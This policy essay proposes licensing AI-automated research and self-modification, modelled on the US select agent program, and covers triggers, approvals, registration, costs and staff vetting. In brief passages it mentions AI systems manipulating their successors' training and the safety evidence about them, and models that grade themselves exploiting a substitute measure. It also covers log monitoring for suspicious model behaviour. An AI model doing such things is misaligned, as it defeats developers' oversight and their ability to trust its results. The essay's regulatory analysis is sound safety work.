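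Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a gradual cap on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Huxiu. A regulator could enforce such a cap only with an agreed measure of capability. A simple candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one-tenth, its perplexity would be 10, as though it were always choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. The measure is cheap to compute, and nobody has to design tasks or grade answers.

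However, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore use it to keep improving its models. This matters especially for automated research, which depends on planning and running experiments over many hours. A perplexity limit might slow the growth of the underlying models, but it would be a poor way to decide who needs this license.

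An activity-based trigger would require a license for specific kinds of work, such as generating training data, choosing experiments or launching training runs. Developers know in advance when they will do this work, and it can matter at any scale. ControlAI wants to go further and prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, even below the compute threshold. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from fixing a bug in a training script, and would block much of the daily work at leading labs. A narrower list, like the list of select agents, would miss whatever its drafters failed to foresee. Developers could also relabel their work, for instance by calling a training experiment an evaluation or a product update.

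Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a variant that is easier to check. According to Huxiu, he wants Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes training a breakthrough model, during which the company could not use the model to develop the next generation. An inspector can establish when training ended much more easily than how far AI has automated a laboratory. The law would still need to define "use", since the company's engineers might want the new model's help with ordinary programming.

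The remaining trigger is the absence of human approval. It fits autonomous self-modification best, because it would require a license whenever an AI system can make changes that no person has approved. It would not cover dangerous work that people do approve, and a developer could avoid it by paying someone to approve every change without review. Regulators could try to detect this by checking how long approvers spend on each change and how many they reject. A better check would be to plant known faults among the proposed changes and count how many the approvers catch.

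Each trigger covers a weakness in another, so a sensible law would combine them. It could require developers to get a license before letting an AI system choose changes to a model's weights, training data, grading or training code, if those changes can take effect before a person has reviewed them. This requirement would apply only to models above a threshold of total compute or tested capability, which would exempt students and most small companies. Developers would also need specific approval to train a successor that an AI system had largely designed, even if a person signed off on the launch.

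### Four cases

The table shows how each trigger would treat four kinds of work, and what the combined rule would require.

| | Compute | Capability | Activity | No human approval | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts AI-written training code | Only if the training run is large | If the coding model scores high enough | Yes, if the law covers any AI help | No | No license |
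| Agents search over training settings overnight | Only if the law adds up the runs | If the agents score high enough | Yes | Yes, unless approving the search is enough | License if the results go straight into a large model |
| A model generates the data and grades used to update it | Rarely, for small updates | If the model scores high enough | Yes | Depends on what counts as a change | License if new versions take over unreviewed |
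| An agent designs and launches the training of a successor | Only if the successor is large | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves the launch | License and specific approval |

The engineer's case is the most common, and exempting it carries some risk. An engineer who receives 4,000 lines of code may accept them after looking for only a minute. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. But a law that treated every hasty code review as unlicensed research would cover nearly every company that trains models. Code review standards would work better as a condition on companies that already hold a license for another activity.

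Engineers have long used ordinary software to search for good training settings, such as the size of each update to the weights, within a range that a person has set. An AI agent that picks values from the same range adds little danger. That changes if the agent can rewrite the training code or redefine what counts as a good result, because then nobody has set the limits of the search. The combined rule applies if the winning settings go directly into the next large training run, but not if a researcher reads the results and decides what to use.

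The usual definition of self-modification is flawed, as the case of a model that produces its own data and grades shows. In all modern training, an algorithm adjusts the weights many thousands of times, and nobody approves each adjustment. A law that required approval of "each change" would therefore cover the whole field. It would have to count a change only when an updated version replaces the old one or produces data for another round. A person could then compare the two versions on tests the model did not write. This comparison matters because, according to Huxiu, when answers can't be readily verified, a model that grades itself against a substitute measure learns to exploit the measure, and its real abilities decline. Such a loop could do this with very little compute, so the floor should depend on the size of the model, not the update.

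When an AI agent designs and launches the training of its successor, the work is plainly automated research. The easiest way for a developer to avoid that label would be to have an employee press the launch button, so the combined rule depends on who made the main design choices. Some cases would still be disputed. If an agent proposes ten designs and a researcher picks one, the researcher has made a real choice, but only among options the agent selected. A regulator would probably have to decide such cases one at a time and publish the answers, as tax authorities do.

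### An approval procedure

CDC's review of restricted experiments is a usable template for AI work that needs specific approval. The developer would apply in writing, as a laboratory does. The application would identify the starting model by a digital fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters the weights. It would state the purpose of the work, which AI systems would carry it out and what they could alter. It would also give the maximum compute and number of rounds, the agents' tools and network access, the points at which a person decides whether to continue, and the results that would make the developer stop. The developer would also have to say whether a method with a person approving each round would work instead, as a laboratory must address alternative methods in a drug-resistance request to CDC.

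Technical staff, perhaps at CAISI, would first decide whether the work met the legal definition. CDC found that most requests did not, so this step alone could settle many applications. A committee of experts in machine learning and security would consider applications that raised a new issue, and a named official would decide them. Later applicants could rely on the written reasons as precedent.

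The conditions would limit what the agents could do if the developer had misjudged them. The software that allocates computing time could enforce the compute ceiling automatically. People outside the project could test each new version before it came into use, and the developer could delete any that failed, much as CDC can require a laboratory to destroy its strains when a study ends. The regulator could also require complete logs. Anthropic already plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models.

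Deciding when an approval expires is harder than it is for pathogens. ControlAI suggests automatic approval for applications substantially similar to existing ones, provided capabilities have not risen significantly. But the purpose of self-improvement is to raise capabilities, so a successful project would soon outgrow its approval. Google has a procedure that a regulator could adapt. When the company finishes a further round of training on a model, it checks whether the new version has gained enough ability to undermine its earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. A license could make this more concrete by requiring a new application whenever:

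- a version scores above the range that the developer predicted in its application
- the agents gain control over something the application excluded, such as the tests or the grading
- the project needs more compute or more rounds than the regulator approved
- the developer switches to a different starting model or removes a point at which a person decides

The rule on scores gives developers a reason to predict large gains, so that no result exceeds the range. Reviewers could respond by attaching stricter conditions to applications that predict larger gains.

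### Whether reviewers could keep up

The CDC received an average of 14 restricted-experiment requests a year between 2014 and 2021. A frontier AI developer probably runs more experiments than that in a single morning. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 1,000 researchers who each start five training experiments a week. Over 50 weeks, that makes 250,000 experiments. If each review took ten hours, the regulator would need 2.5 million hours a year, or nearly 1,400 full-time reviewers for one company. Even with a tenth as many experiments, it would need about 140 reviewers, and AI agents that run experiments overnight could push the number up again. OpenAI already counts its research experiments, so a regulator could replace these guesses with real figures.

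Reviewing whole projects is much more realistic. If the same company proposed 50 projects a year that needed approval, and each took 200 hours to review, about six people could do the work. Each approval would set limits, and the agents could run any number of experiments within them. Reviewing each major model would involve even fewer decisions. Google, for example, had launched four Gemini 4 models by late November 2026.

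Delay may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. A month's wait is tolerable for a year-long project, but an engineer who discovers that the agents need one more permission will not want to wait for the next committee meeting. Companies would therefore ask for the broadest limits they could get, and a hurried regulator would be tempted to grant them. A fast track for small amendments would help if developers had to pause the affected work until they received an answer. ControlAI suggests funding its proposed regulator from fees on the companies it oversees, which would let the number of reviewers grow with the number of applications.

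## Registration and what it costs researchers

The registration application is long, but most of the burden on a laboratory comes later, from upgrading security and asking permission to make changes.

### One application from start to finish

Because Rift Valley fever virus infects both livestock and people, a university that wants to study it may apply to either CDC or APHIS, but not both. The agency that receives the application then handles all dealings with the university, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

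The Federal Select Agent Program's *Application for Registration for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents* (2017) explains the form's seven sections. In the first four, the university gives its address and officials, a signed certification, a list of the agents, and the names of everyone who will have access. The fifth covers security, emergencies and biosafety for the whole organization, including how long guards or police would take to arrive and who works after hours. The university fills in a separate sixth section for each laboratory room and a separate seventh for each lead scientist, unless the rooms or the work are identical. Work with animals, insects or engineered DNA requires further attachments.

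The responsible official signs the certification that the university meets the regulations. The official also requests an FBI check on each person who needs access, as *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes, and submits any later changes. The official keeps training records, inspects the university's laboratories and procedures, and documents an inspection in writing every year. An alternate can sign and submit forms, but the responsible official must keep control of the decisions behind them.

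A reviewer at the lead agency reads the application and asks for anything missing, and inspectors may visit before the agency approves it. The program sets no standard waiting time because the length of a review depends on the scope and complexity of the work. Former inspectors interviewed by Anderson-Samways and Acharya said that some laboratories never pass this stage, but did not say how many.

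If the university succeeds, it receives a certificate that covers only what the application described. A team with permission to grow the virus in cells that now wants to infect sheep must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. So must a team that wants to store samples in another room. The program now lets the responsible official update the organization's name, table of strains or staff list online without a review, though a new employee still needs approval before starting. A new address or a change to the security arrangements still requires an explanation and the program's approval.

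The certificate lasts three years. About 60 days before it expires, the responsible official must request a renewal and sign the certification again. The agency may send a reminder, but the official is at fault for missing the date.

### Time and money

In 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program estimated that completing the registration form took 4 to 31 hours for CDC and 12 to 19.5 hours for APHIS. In a January 2024 Federal Register notice, CDC expected five new applications a year, at five hours each, for a total of 25 hours. It also expected 144 organizations to file five amendments each, at one hour per amendment, for a total of 720 hours. By this estimate, organizations spend almost 30 times as many hours in total on amendments as on new applications.

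Some of CDC's estimates look far too low. It allowed each organization one hour a year for each of its security, biosafety and emergency plans. The total for all the program's paperwork was 3,504 hours, or at most 15 hours per registered organization. In September 2026 CDC proposed raising the total to 8,919 hours, partly to correct earlier underestimates, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. That is still only about 38 hours per organization.

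In its 2024 notice, CDC counted no cost to laboratories except time. But locks, alarms and building work cost money, and the government knew this when it wrote the rules. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* (December 2002) that the new rule was expected to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in its first year. In surveys that Sandia National Laboratories conducted in 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades from their research funds. Drug regulation has a similar pattern. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that its main cost is the testing a company does before the regulator decides, not the decision itself.

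### Whether the rules slowed research

Stephen Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules in the 1990s, reviewed the evidence on burden in *Pathogen Security*. In the Sandia surveys, more than 20 percent of researchers thought the rules affected their ability to collaborate. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, found that researchers mostly complained about the cost of security, the bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples and barriers to working with foreign colleagues. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed the government should regulate select agents. Many also worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers. These surveys probably missed people who had left the field because of the rules, as more than one prominent scientist had publicly announced they would.

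In their 2010 study, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for signs in the scientific literature that the laws had harmed research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the counts with research funding. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

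| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Funding per anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Funding per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, the control, so some of the increase had nothing to do with select agents. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

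Even these adjusted figures don't isolate the cost of regulation. Funding for bioterrorism research surged at the same time as the laws arrived, and *Klebsiella* research presumably received little of it, so the control cannot separate the effects of the rules from those of the money. A field with a sudden increase in funding may buy equipment, train newcomers and run expensive studies before it publishes much. Morse objects that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work in a dish. He also notes that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants, though that should have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers as well.

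The cost of a paper rose far more for anthrax than for Ebola, which is another reason for doubt, because both agents were under the same rules at the time (Tier 1 did not yet exist). The rules may have added less to the costs of Ebola laboratories because they already worked at the highest level of containment. Anthrax research may also have attracted more of the new money after the 2001 anthrax letters.

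By other measures the field grew. Dias and colleagues found more papers, more researchers and more newcomers after 2002, though many of the newcomers did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Most of the scientists they interviewed thought collaboration had increased, although nearly all complained of paperwork, and exchanging samples had become slower. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* suggested a worse result. The rules probably made each study slower and more expensive, but nobody knows by how much, and for anthrax and Ebola the new funding more than made up for it.

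A better test would examine research on an agent whose legal status changed while its funding did not. The removal of three *Brucella* species from the select agent list in January 2025 may make this possible, if researchers compare later work on those species with work on similar livestock diseases.

The new rules also led some microbiologists to destroy their microbes, a loss that doesn't show up in publications. Microbiologists keep collections of strains for decades, and old influenza samples, for example, helped researchers understand a later pandemic strain. After hearing that colleagues were destroying microbes, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed microbiologists across the country and documented 13 cases of this, involving viruses, bacteria and fungi, according to KUNC's *Curbs on pathogens pose dilemma for scientists* (2011). Imperiale cautioned that the survey could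 not show how common the practice was and might have missed many cases.

Morse is more skeptical. He notes that the program worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, that some collections had been lost earlier for lack of money, and that people may have destroyed others because of the cost of upkeep under the rules, rather than the rules themselves. That last point is a weak defense, because a cost the rules impose is one of their effects. Destroying a strain can also do more lasting harm than a year of slow paperwork, because the laboratory may never find that strain again.

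*Trimming tiers* describes a longer-term problem. The rules discourage laboratories from studying listed agents, so scientists take longer to produce the vaccines, treatments and data that could justify taking an agent off the list. The agent stays listed, which discourages research further. A license for AI could have the same effect if it made safety research on the covered systems as hard as building them.

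### Who would register AI research

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator can run an approval system only if it can identify what it is regulating and which firm is responsible. In drug regulation, these are the molecule and its "sponsor", the company that submits the application, even if another company discovered the drug. These are harder to identify in AI development, since one company may design a model, another may own the computers and a third may adapt the result.

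*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Gregory Smith, 2024) suggests that each stage of development could have its own license. Microsoft, for example, would hold a license for data centers approved for training frontier models. OpenAI would need one license to train a model in one of those data centers and another to release it.

For automated research and autonomous self-modification, the developer should hold the main registration, because it decides what its AI systems may change. A data center's owner can see how many chips a customer is using but often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent designed the job. Registering each project separately would create many short-lived registrations, and a project cannot pay a fine after it ends. The select agent program avoids this problem by registering the organization and describing its rooms and lead scientists in that registration. An AI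 developer could list its data centers and projects the same way.

Data center owners would still need a simpler registration covering physical security and access to the machines. They could refuse to run covered work for a developer that has no certificate. If several companies worked together, one of them would have to act as sponsor and take responsibility for the whole project.

### What the file would contain

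*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of frontier models and cites the select agent program as one precedent. Before releasing a model, developers would report its size, training compute, data, general design, hardware, security measures and test results. They would check the entry twice a year, and those that failed to comply would pay a fine based on their turnover. Businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that the models were registered. The proposal includes no license or safety standards, to keep the burden low.

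Such a registry would be a useful start, but it would miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. It would also describe the model and say little about the process that is changing it. A registration for automated research would have to come before the work, and could follow the structure of the laboratory form:

| What a laboratory files | What an AI developer would file |
|---|---|
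| Its address, owner and officials | The developer, its owners and its computing suppliers |
| The responsible official's certification | The same |
| Select agents | The models that do the research and the models they alter, with size, compute and test results |
| People with access | Anyone who can copy weights, widen an agent's permissions or approve a new version |
| Security, emergency and biosafety arrangements | Protection of weights, limits on network access, and the procedure for halting work and restoring an earlier version |
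| Each laboratory room | Each data center or separate computing cluster |
| Each lead scientist's work | Each project's purpose, what its agents may alter and who supervises them |

Companies already hold much of this information in their permission settings and job records, so software could fill in part of the file and keep it current. The regulator would have to guard the file closely, because a thief could learn from it where the most valuable weights are and whose account can reach them. McKernon and colleagues want even their simpler registry to be confidential.

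A developer would also have to keep track of which models it has. Learn Laws reports that since 2003 the select agent program has learned of at least 100 cases in which select agents were found at places not registered to hold them. Some had belonged to scientists who had since left, and others had outdated names on their labels. AI developers save many intermediate copies of a model during training, and an old copy in a former employee's storage account could be just as easy to forget.

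### A responsible official for AI

The head of research would understand the work best but would be under pressure to finish the next model. A company lawyer would have less reason to cut corners but might not notice that an agent had gained access to its own tests. A senior security or safety executive is probably the best choice, if that person reports to the board and can stop any covered job without asking the research team. An AI system should not hold the post, because a person must be legally accountable for false statements.

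The responsible official's role would be harder in an AI company than in a biology laboratory, where the official can walk into a room and count vials. An AI company may run thousands of computing jobs in several data centers, many of them starting overnight, so it would need alternates on duty day and night with the same power to stop a job. The official would also depend on monitoring software, and should be able to have someone outside the research team check it.

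Biologists fear committing accidental violations, and officials at AI developers could have the same fear. If a developer's official risked prosecution for every unauthorized change an AI agent made, few capable people would accept the job. The law could reserve personal penalties for officials who knowingly sign a false certification or ignore a warning, and hold the company liable for other violations.

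### Which changes would need an amendment

CDC expects an average of five amendments a year from each organization that files them. A frontier developer could exceed that in a day if it needed permission for every new chip, employee and version of a model. Where possible, the certificate should therefore set limits, such as a maximum amount of compute at each data center, and the developer should be free to make changes within them without an amendment.

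A new data center, a new computing supplier or a weaker security plan should need advance approval, as should a project that lets AI agents alter something not listed in the file, such as a model's training data. Replacing the responsible official should require a new signature, as it does for laboratories. Staff changes could be made online once the person has passed any required vetting.

New versions of a model are harder to register. When scientists grow a microbe in rising doses of an antibiotic until it becomes more resistant, the select agent program requires them to record the result as a separate strain. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable ones. That would work for a company that releases a few models a year, but a system that updates itself every week would produce about 26 versions between half-yearly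 reviews, and the most capable version might change with each update. Software could automatically add each version and its test results to the file, and the developer would need approval only if a version went beyond what the certificate allowed.

### Whether a license would protect the largest companies

A license adds costs that do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of a $20 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Smith, who favors licensing, warns that overly broad or complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Regulators may find that outcome convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems may work partly because an industry has few firms, which are easier to watch.

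Supporters reply that the license would cover only the riskiest work, which few developers do. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model would not need a license.

The experience of small laboratories somewhat supports the objection. In 2002 the government expected its rule to affect more than 1,500 institutions, but only 521 were registered at the end of 2003, and fewer than half that number are registered now. There are only about five new applications a year, so few newcomers replace the institutions that leave. A laboratory that kept one listed microbe as a sideline would have found it hard to justify the first-year costs the government expected.

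But there are possible explanations other than regulation. The original forecast may have been too high. The list also shrank from 79 agents in 2008 to 66 after the 2010 executive order, according to *Trimming tiers*, so some laboratories no longer had to register. And Dias and colleagues found that anthrax and Ebola research spread to more institutions after the laws, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Generous funding probably gave those institutions a reason to accept the burden of registering. Nobody seems to have established which laboratories left the program, how large they were or why they left, though that information would settle much of the argument.

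For AI, the reply holds for most small companies, but not for the few that matter most for competition. A start-up may try to challenge the leading developers by automating research, and it would then need a license while it was still small. It might reach the threshold by building on a model that anyone can download, without training a large model itself. As methods improve, more such companies would reach any fixed level of capability.

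The subsidies Anderljung and colleagues proposed would help these companies, as would fees that rise with a developer's computing budget. Sharing facilities could save them even more. Under the select agent program, a scientist with clearance at one registered organization can work at another, which lists the person as an unescorted visitor. A small AI developer could similarly rent space in a data center the regulator had approved, and rely on its guards, hardware protections and monitoring instead of paying for its own. But the developer might then depend on a competitor such as Google, which both rents out computing power and develops frontier models.

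## Vetting the people who have access

The FBI checks everyone with access to select agents, and employers also assess staff who work with Tier 1 agents. Military laboratories use a stricter reliability program for those staff.

### The FBI check

The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines access as possessing an agent or having "the ability to gain possession" of one. A cleaner who could open a freezer containing agents therefore needs approval, even if the cleaner never touches them. According to a Federal Select Agent Program FAQ, a cleaner who has no way to reach the agents needs only an escort who has passed the checks.

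An applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. Analysts then search criminal, immigration, terrorism and court records, Canadian police data, some government mental health records and classified FBI files, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). They are looking for legal bars, which apply to anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
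- is a fugitive
- unlawfully uses a controlled drug
- is in the United States illegally
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution on record
- is a citizen of a country that the US government designates as a sponsor of terrorism, and is not a permanent US resident
- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization

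CDC or APHIS makes the final decision. It must refuse anyone who falls under one of these bars, and it may also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. An approval lasts up to three years. If the police arrest an approved person during that time, the FBI gets an automatic notice.

By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and identified 500 restricted people, or about 0.6 percent. In 2024 it restricted 18 people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one was barred on mental health grounds. None had a recorded link to terrorism.

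The bars leave little room for judgment. A conviction counts no matter how old it is, and someone who has used marijuana in the past year can lose access even in a state where it is legal. In 2009, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that officials deciding appeals consider the circumstances, not just factual errors. According to the National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, 22 of the first 58 appeals succeeded. All four appeals in 2024 failed.

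In 2003 a senior Defense Department official asked the FBI to exempt 400 employees who already held security clearances from the select agent check. The government refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the select agent check and the clearance investigation also covered different things. The FBI searched terrorism and immigration databases that a Top Secret investigation did not routinely cover, but a Top Secret investigation included interviews with references and former spouses. The select agent check relies on existing records and includes no interviews with people who know the applicant.

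### Employers and the military

Employers must assess the suitability of people who have access to Tier 1 agents. About half of registered organizations, 119 of 230, held these agents in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) describes what these employers must do and suggests how to do it. The table compares these assessments with the military program, set out in the Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020).

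| | FBI security risk assessment | Employer's suitability assessment | Military reliability program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Everyone with access to any select agent | Everyone with access to Tier 1 agents | Anyone with unescorted access to Tier 1 agents in a military laboratory |
| What it examines | Government records | Typically work, education and criminal history, references and behavior | Eligibility for a Secret clearance, physical and mental health, drug use, personnel records and interviews |
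| How often | Every three years, with arrest notices in between | Before access, then on a schedule the employer sets | Before access, then continually, with random drug tests |
| Who decides | CDC or APHIS, after the FBI checks for legal bars | The employer, usually through its responsible official | A certifying official and the responsible official, who must agree |
| What ends access | A legal bar, or the agencies' judgment that the person is a danger | The employer's judgment that the person is unsuitable | A failed drug test, loss of clearance eligibility, a health problem that affects the work, hiding a problem, or a judgment of unreliability |

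The regulations require employers to assess people before and during Tier 1 work, give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and each other, and train staff to use it. They leave most of the details to the employer. The guidance suggests weighing the "whole person", including how long ago an offense happened and whether the applicant was honest about it. Credit checks and drug tests are optional. Signs worth reporting include unexplained absences, unjustified anger, unauthorized work outside normal hours and experiments that do not match a person's project. Employers do not have to offer an appeal, though losing access can damage a scientist's career.

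The military program gives people under suspicion more protection than the civilian rules do. The certifying official suspends a person immediately on learning of a possible reason for removal, but must give written reasons within 15 working days. The person then has 10 working days to reply. Members of the program must report any medical treatment or medication to a military medical officer. The civilian rules don't require this, though they do require an occupational health program for Tier 1 staff. The Federal Select Agent Program lets employers decide whether that program should include monitoring medications.

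### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

Ivins had a long history of mental illness. In 2000 he sought psychiatric treatment, wrote to a friend about paranoid and delusional thoughts, and told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had also burgled the houses of a college sorority that obsessed him. But he had no felony conviction, and voluntary treatment does not disqualify anyone under the FBI check. He held a security clearance and continued to work with anthrax for years after the check became compulsory in 2003. He also passed a polygraph test in 2002. According to the Justice Department's 2010 summary of the investigation,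 examiners reviewed the results after investigators began to suspect him and concluded that he had used tricks to beat the test.

A federal judge allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to read his sealed medical records. Their 2011 report concluded that he had been psychologically disposed to carry out the attacks and had the motive and means. It also found that his history when the Army hired him in 1980 would have ruled out a Secret clearance if the Army had known about it, and that screeners could have found it in his medical records. But the panel was studying a man the FBI had already blamed for the attacks, and it is much easier to see a pattern in someone's past when you believe you know what he later did.

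The scientific evidence against him was also weaker than prosecutors had suggested. Spores in the letters shared several unusual genetic variants with spores from a flask that Ivins kept. Another National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that this was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee took no position on his guilt. The Justice Department had also relied on other evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory before the mailings.

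The panel's finding about his records matters for vetting even if he was innocent, because few employers would knowingly give anthrax to someone who had described a plan to poison a person. The current military program would be more likely than the FBI check to catch such a case, because a medical officer reviews each member's mental health. But it still depends partly on people reporting their own treatment, and they know that reporting it could end their careers.

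### The advice against a national program

After the FBI named Ivins, the government considered requiring every select agent laboratory to run a reliability program like the military's. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, advised against it. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board argued that the rules were already much stricter than in 2001 and that there was little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous insiders.

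The board also feared that the program could drive talented young scientists into other fields and push research out of universities or to countries with looser rules. Cutting select agent researchers off from their colleagues might even make an insider attack more likely. NSABB thought the nuclear model fit poorly because most select agents occur in nature and can grow from a tiny sample, whereas nuclear material comes in fixed quantities. It preferred engaged managers, a stronger sense of responsibility among staff and a select agent list divided by risk.

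NSABB called the insider risk "very likely to be quite small", based on history. That is weak evidence of how much harm one insider could do, and the FBI had just attributed the worst biological attack in recent American history to an insider, Bruce Ivins. The board had received no briefing on what the FBI had learned about Ivins as an employee, which was probably the most relevant evidence there was.

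The board based part of its case on the FBI's low rate of denials. It inferred that employers were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the check deterred such people from applying. The National Academies committee pointed out that the low rate could also mean the check was too lenient. Nobody knows how many dangerous people apply, so the rate cannot show which interpretation is correct.

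The government's October 2012 Tier 1 rules were a compromise. They required employers to assess their staff but did not impose the military's medical reviews, drug tests or clearances on civilian laboratories.

### Can screening predict an insider attack?

The National Academies committee found that polygraphs do better than chance, though far from perfectly, when an examiner asks about a specific past event. They do worse at screening, where the questions are vaguer and the aim is to predict what someone will do. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past behavior at work, can predict ordinary misconduct such as theft, but the committee found no research linking their results to security violations.

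Personality tests can help identify mental disorders, but most terrorists do not have one. Studies of imprisoned terrorists have found rates of mental illness at or below those of the general population. A screen designed to find people like Ivins would therefore miss someone who was calm, well liked and committed to a cause.

Even a good test struggles when offenders are very rare. Suppose that one of the program's 8,902 approved people is planning an attack, and that a screen catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people. These figures are generous for any test now in use. The expected number of innocent people flagged is

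8,901 × 0.05 ≈ 445

and the chance that a flagged person is the attacker is

0.9 / (0.9 + 445) ≈ 0.2 percent

So the program would have to investigate about 445 innocent scientists to have a 90 percent chance of flagging the attacker. Even with ten attackers, a flagged person would have only a 2 percent chance of being guilty. With one attacker, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000 if a flagged person were to be as likely guilty as innocent.

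Repeating the screen increases the chance that innocent staff will fail it at some point. If each test wrongly failed 5 percent of innocent people and the errors were independent, an innocent scientist tested every three years over a 30-year career would have about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95^10).

Making the test less sensitive reduces the number of loyal employees it flags but lets more spies through. An earlier National Academies study of polygraphs gives the hypothetical example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, while one set to flag only about 40 loyal employees would miss eight of the spies.

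This is a strong argument against dismissing anyone because of a test, but a weaker one against screening at all. If a flag led only to a short, confidential interview, a good chance of stopping a mass-casualty attack might justify 445 interviews. But rumors spread, and specialists who feel wronged may stay in the same small field. Screening can also make managers complacent. For example, an employer that tests applicants for honesty and then takes down its security cameras may end up with more theft.

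The National Academies committee put more trust in watching for changes after hiring. In many cases of espionage and violence, the person had shown signs beforehand, and trained colleagues are more likely to notice them. But this evidence comes mostly from studies of offenders, so it does not show how many innocent people also become withdrawn or make more mistakes when they are ill or getting divorced. Reports from colleagues have the same base-rate problem as a test. They work best for offering help early, as the committee recommended, because help does no harm to someone who was never a threat.

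### Staff at AI developers

The select agent definition of access suits AI well. It would cover anyone who can copy a model's weights, whether or not their job requires it, including system administrators and some employees of the data center's owner. For automated AI research, it should also cover people who can change what the AI agents are allowed to modify, edit the data or grading used in training, or switch off the monitoring. Someone who only sends questions to a model would not need vetting, since they cannot take or alter it.

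A developer can reduce the number of people with access before vetting anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests dividing Tier 1 staff into those who currently need no access, those who need it only during working hours and those who need it at all times. Access on a computer system can be narrower still. For example, an engineer's permission to work with one model could expire automatically after one afternoon.

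Anthropic already limits access to its weights in a similar way. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because model weights are very large files, the limits would slow a thief even if the two-person requirement failed.

A two-person rule avoids much of the base-rate problem because nobody has to predict who will turn out to be dangerous. If one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights, the chance that two randomly chosen employees would both do so is one in a million. But a thief can choose an accomplice or ask an honest colleague for a favor. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI computing systems. According to his indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's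 badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working there while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. For the most sensitive actions, the system should choose the second approver, preferably from another team.

The select agent rules on foreign staff would work badly for AI. The nationality bar covers only countries designated as sponsors of terrorism, and China is not one of them, so a Chinese citizen with a valid visa can pass the FBI check. That makes sense for a program built to stop terrorists, but theft by a rival government is a more obvious threat for AI. Barring all Chinese citizens would exclude many of the field's researchers and still miss most of the routes a foreign intelligence service could use.

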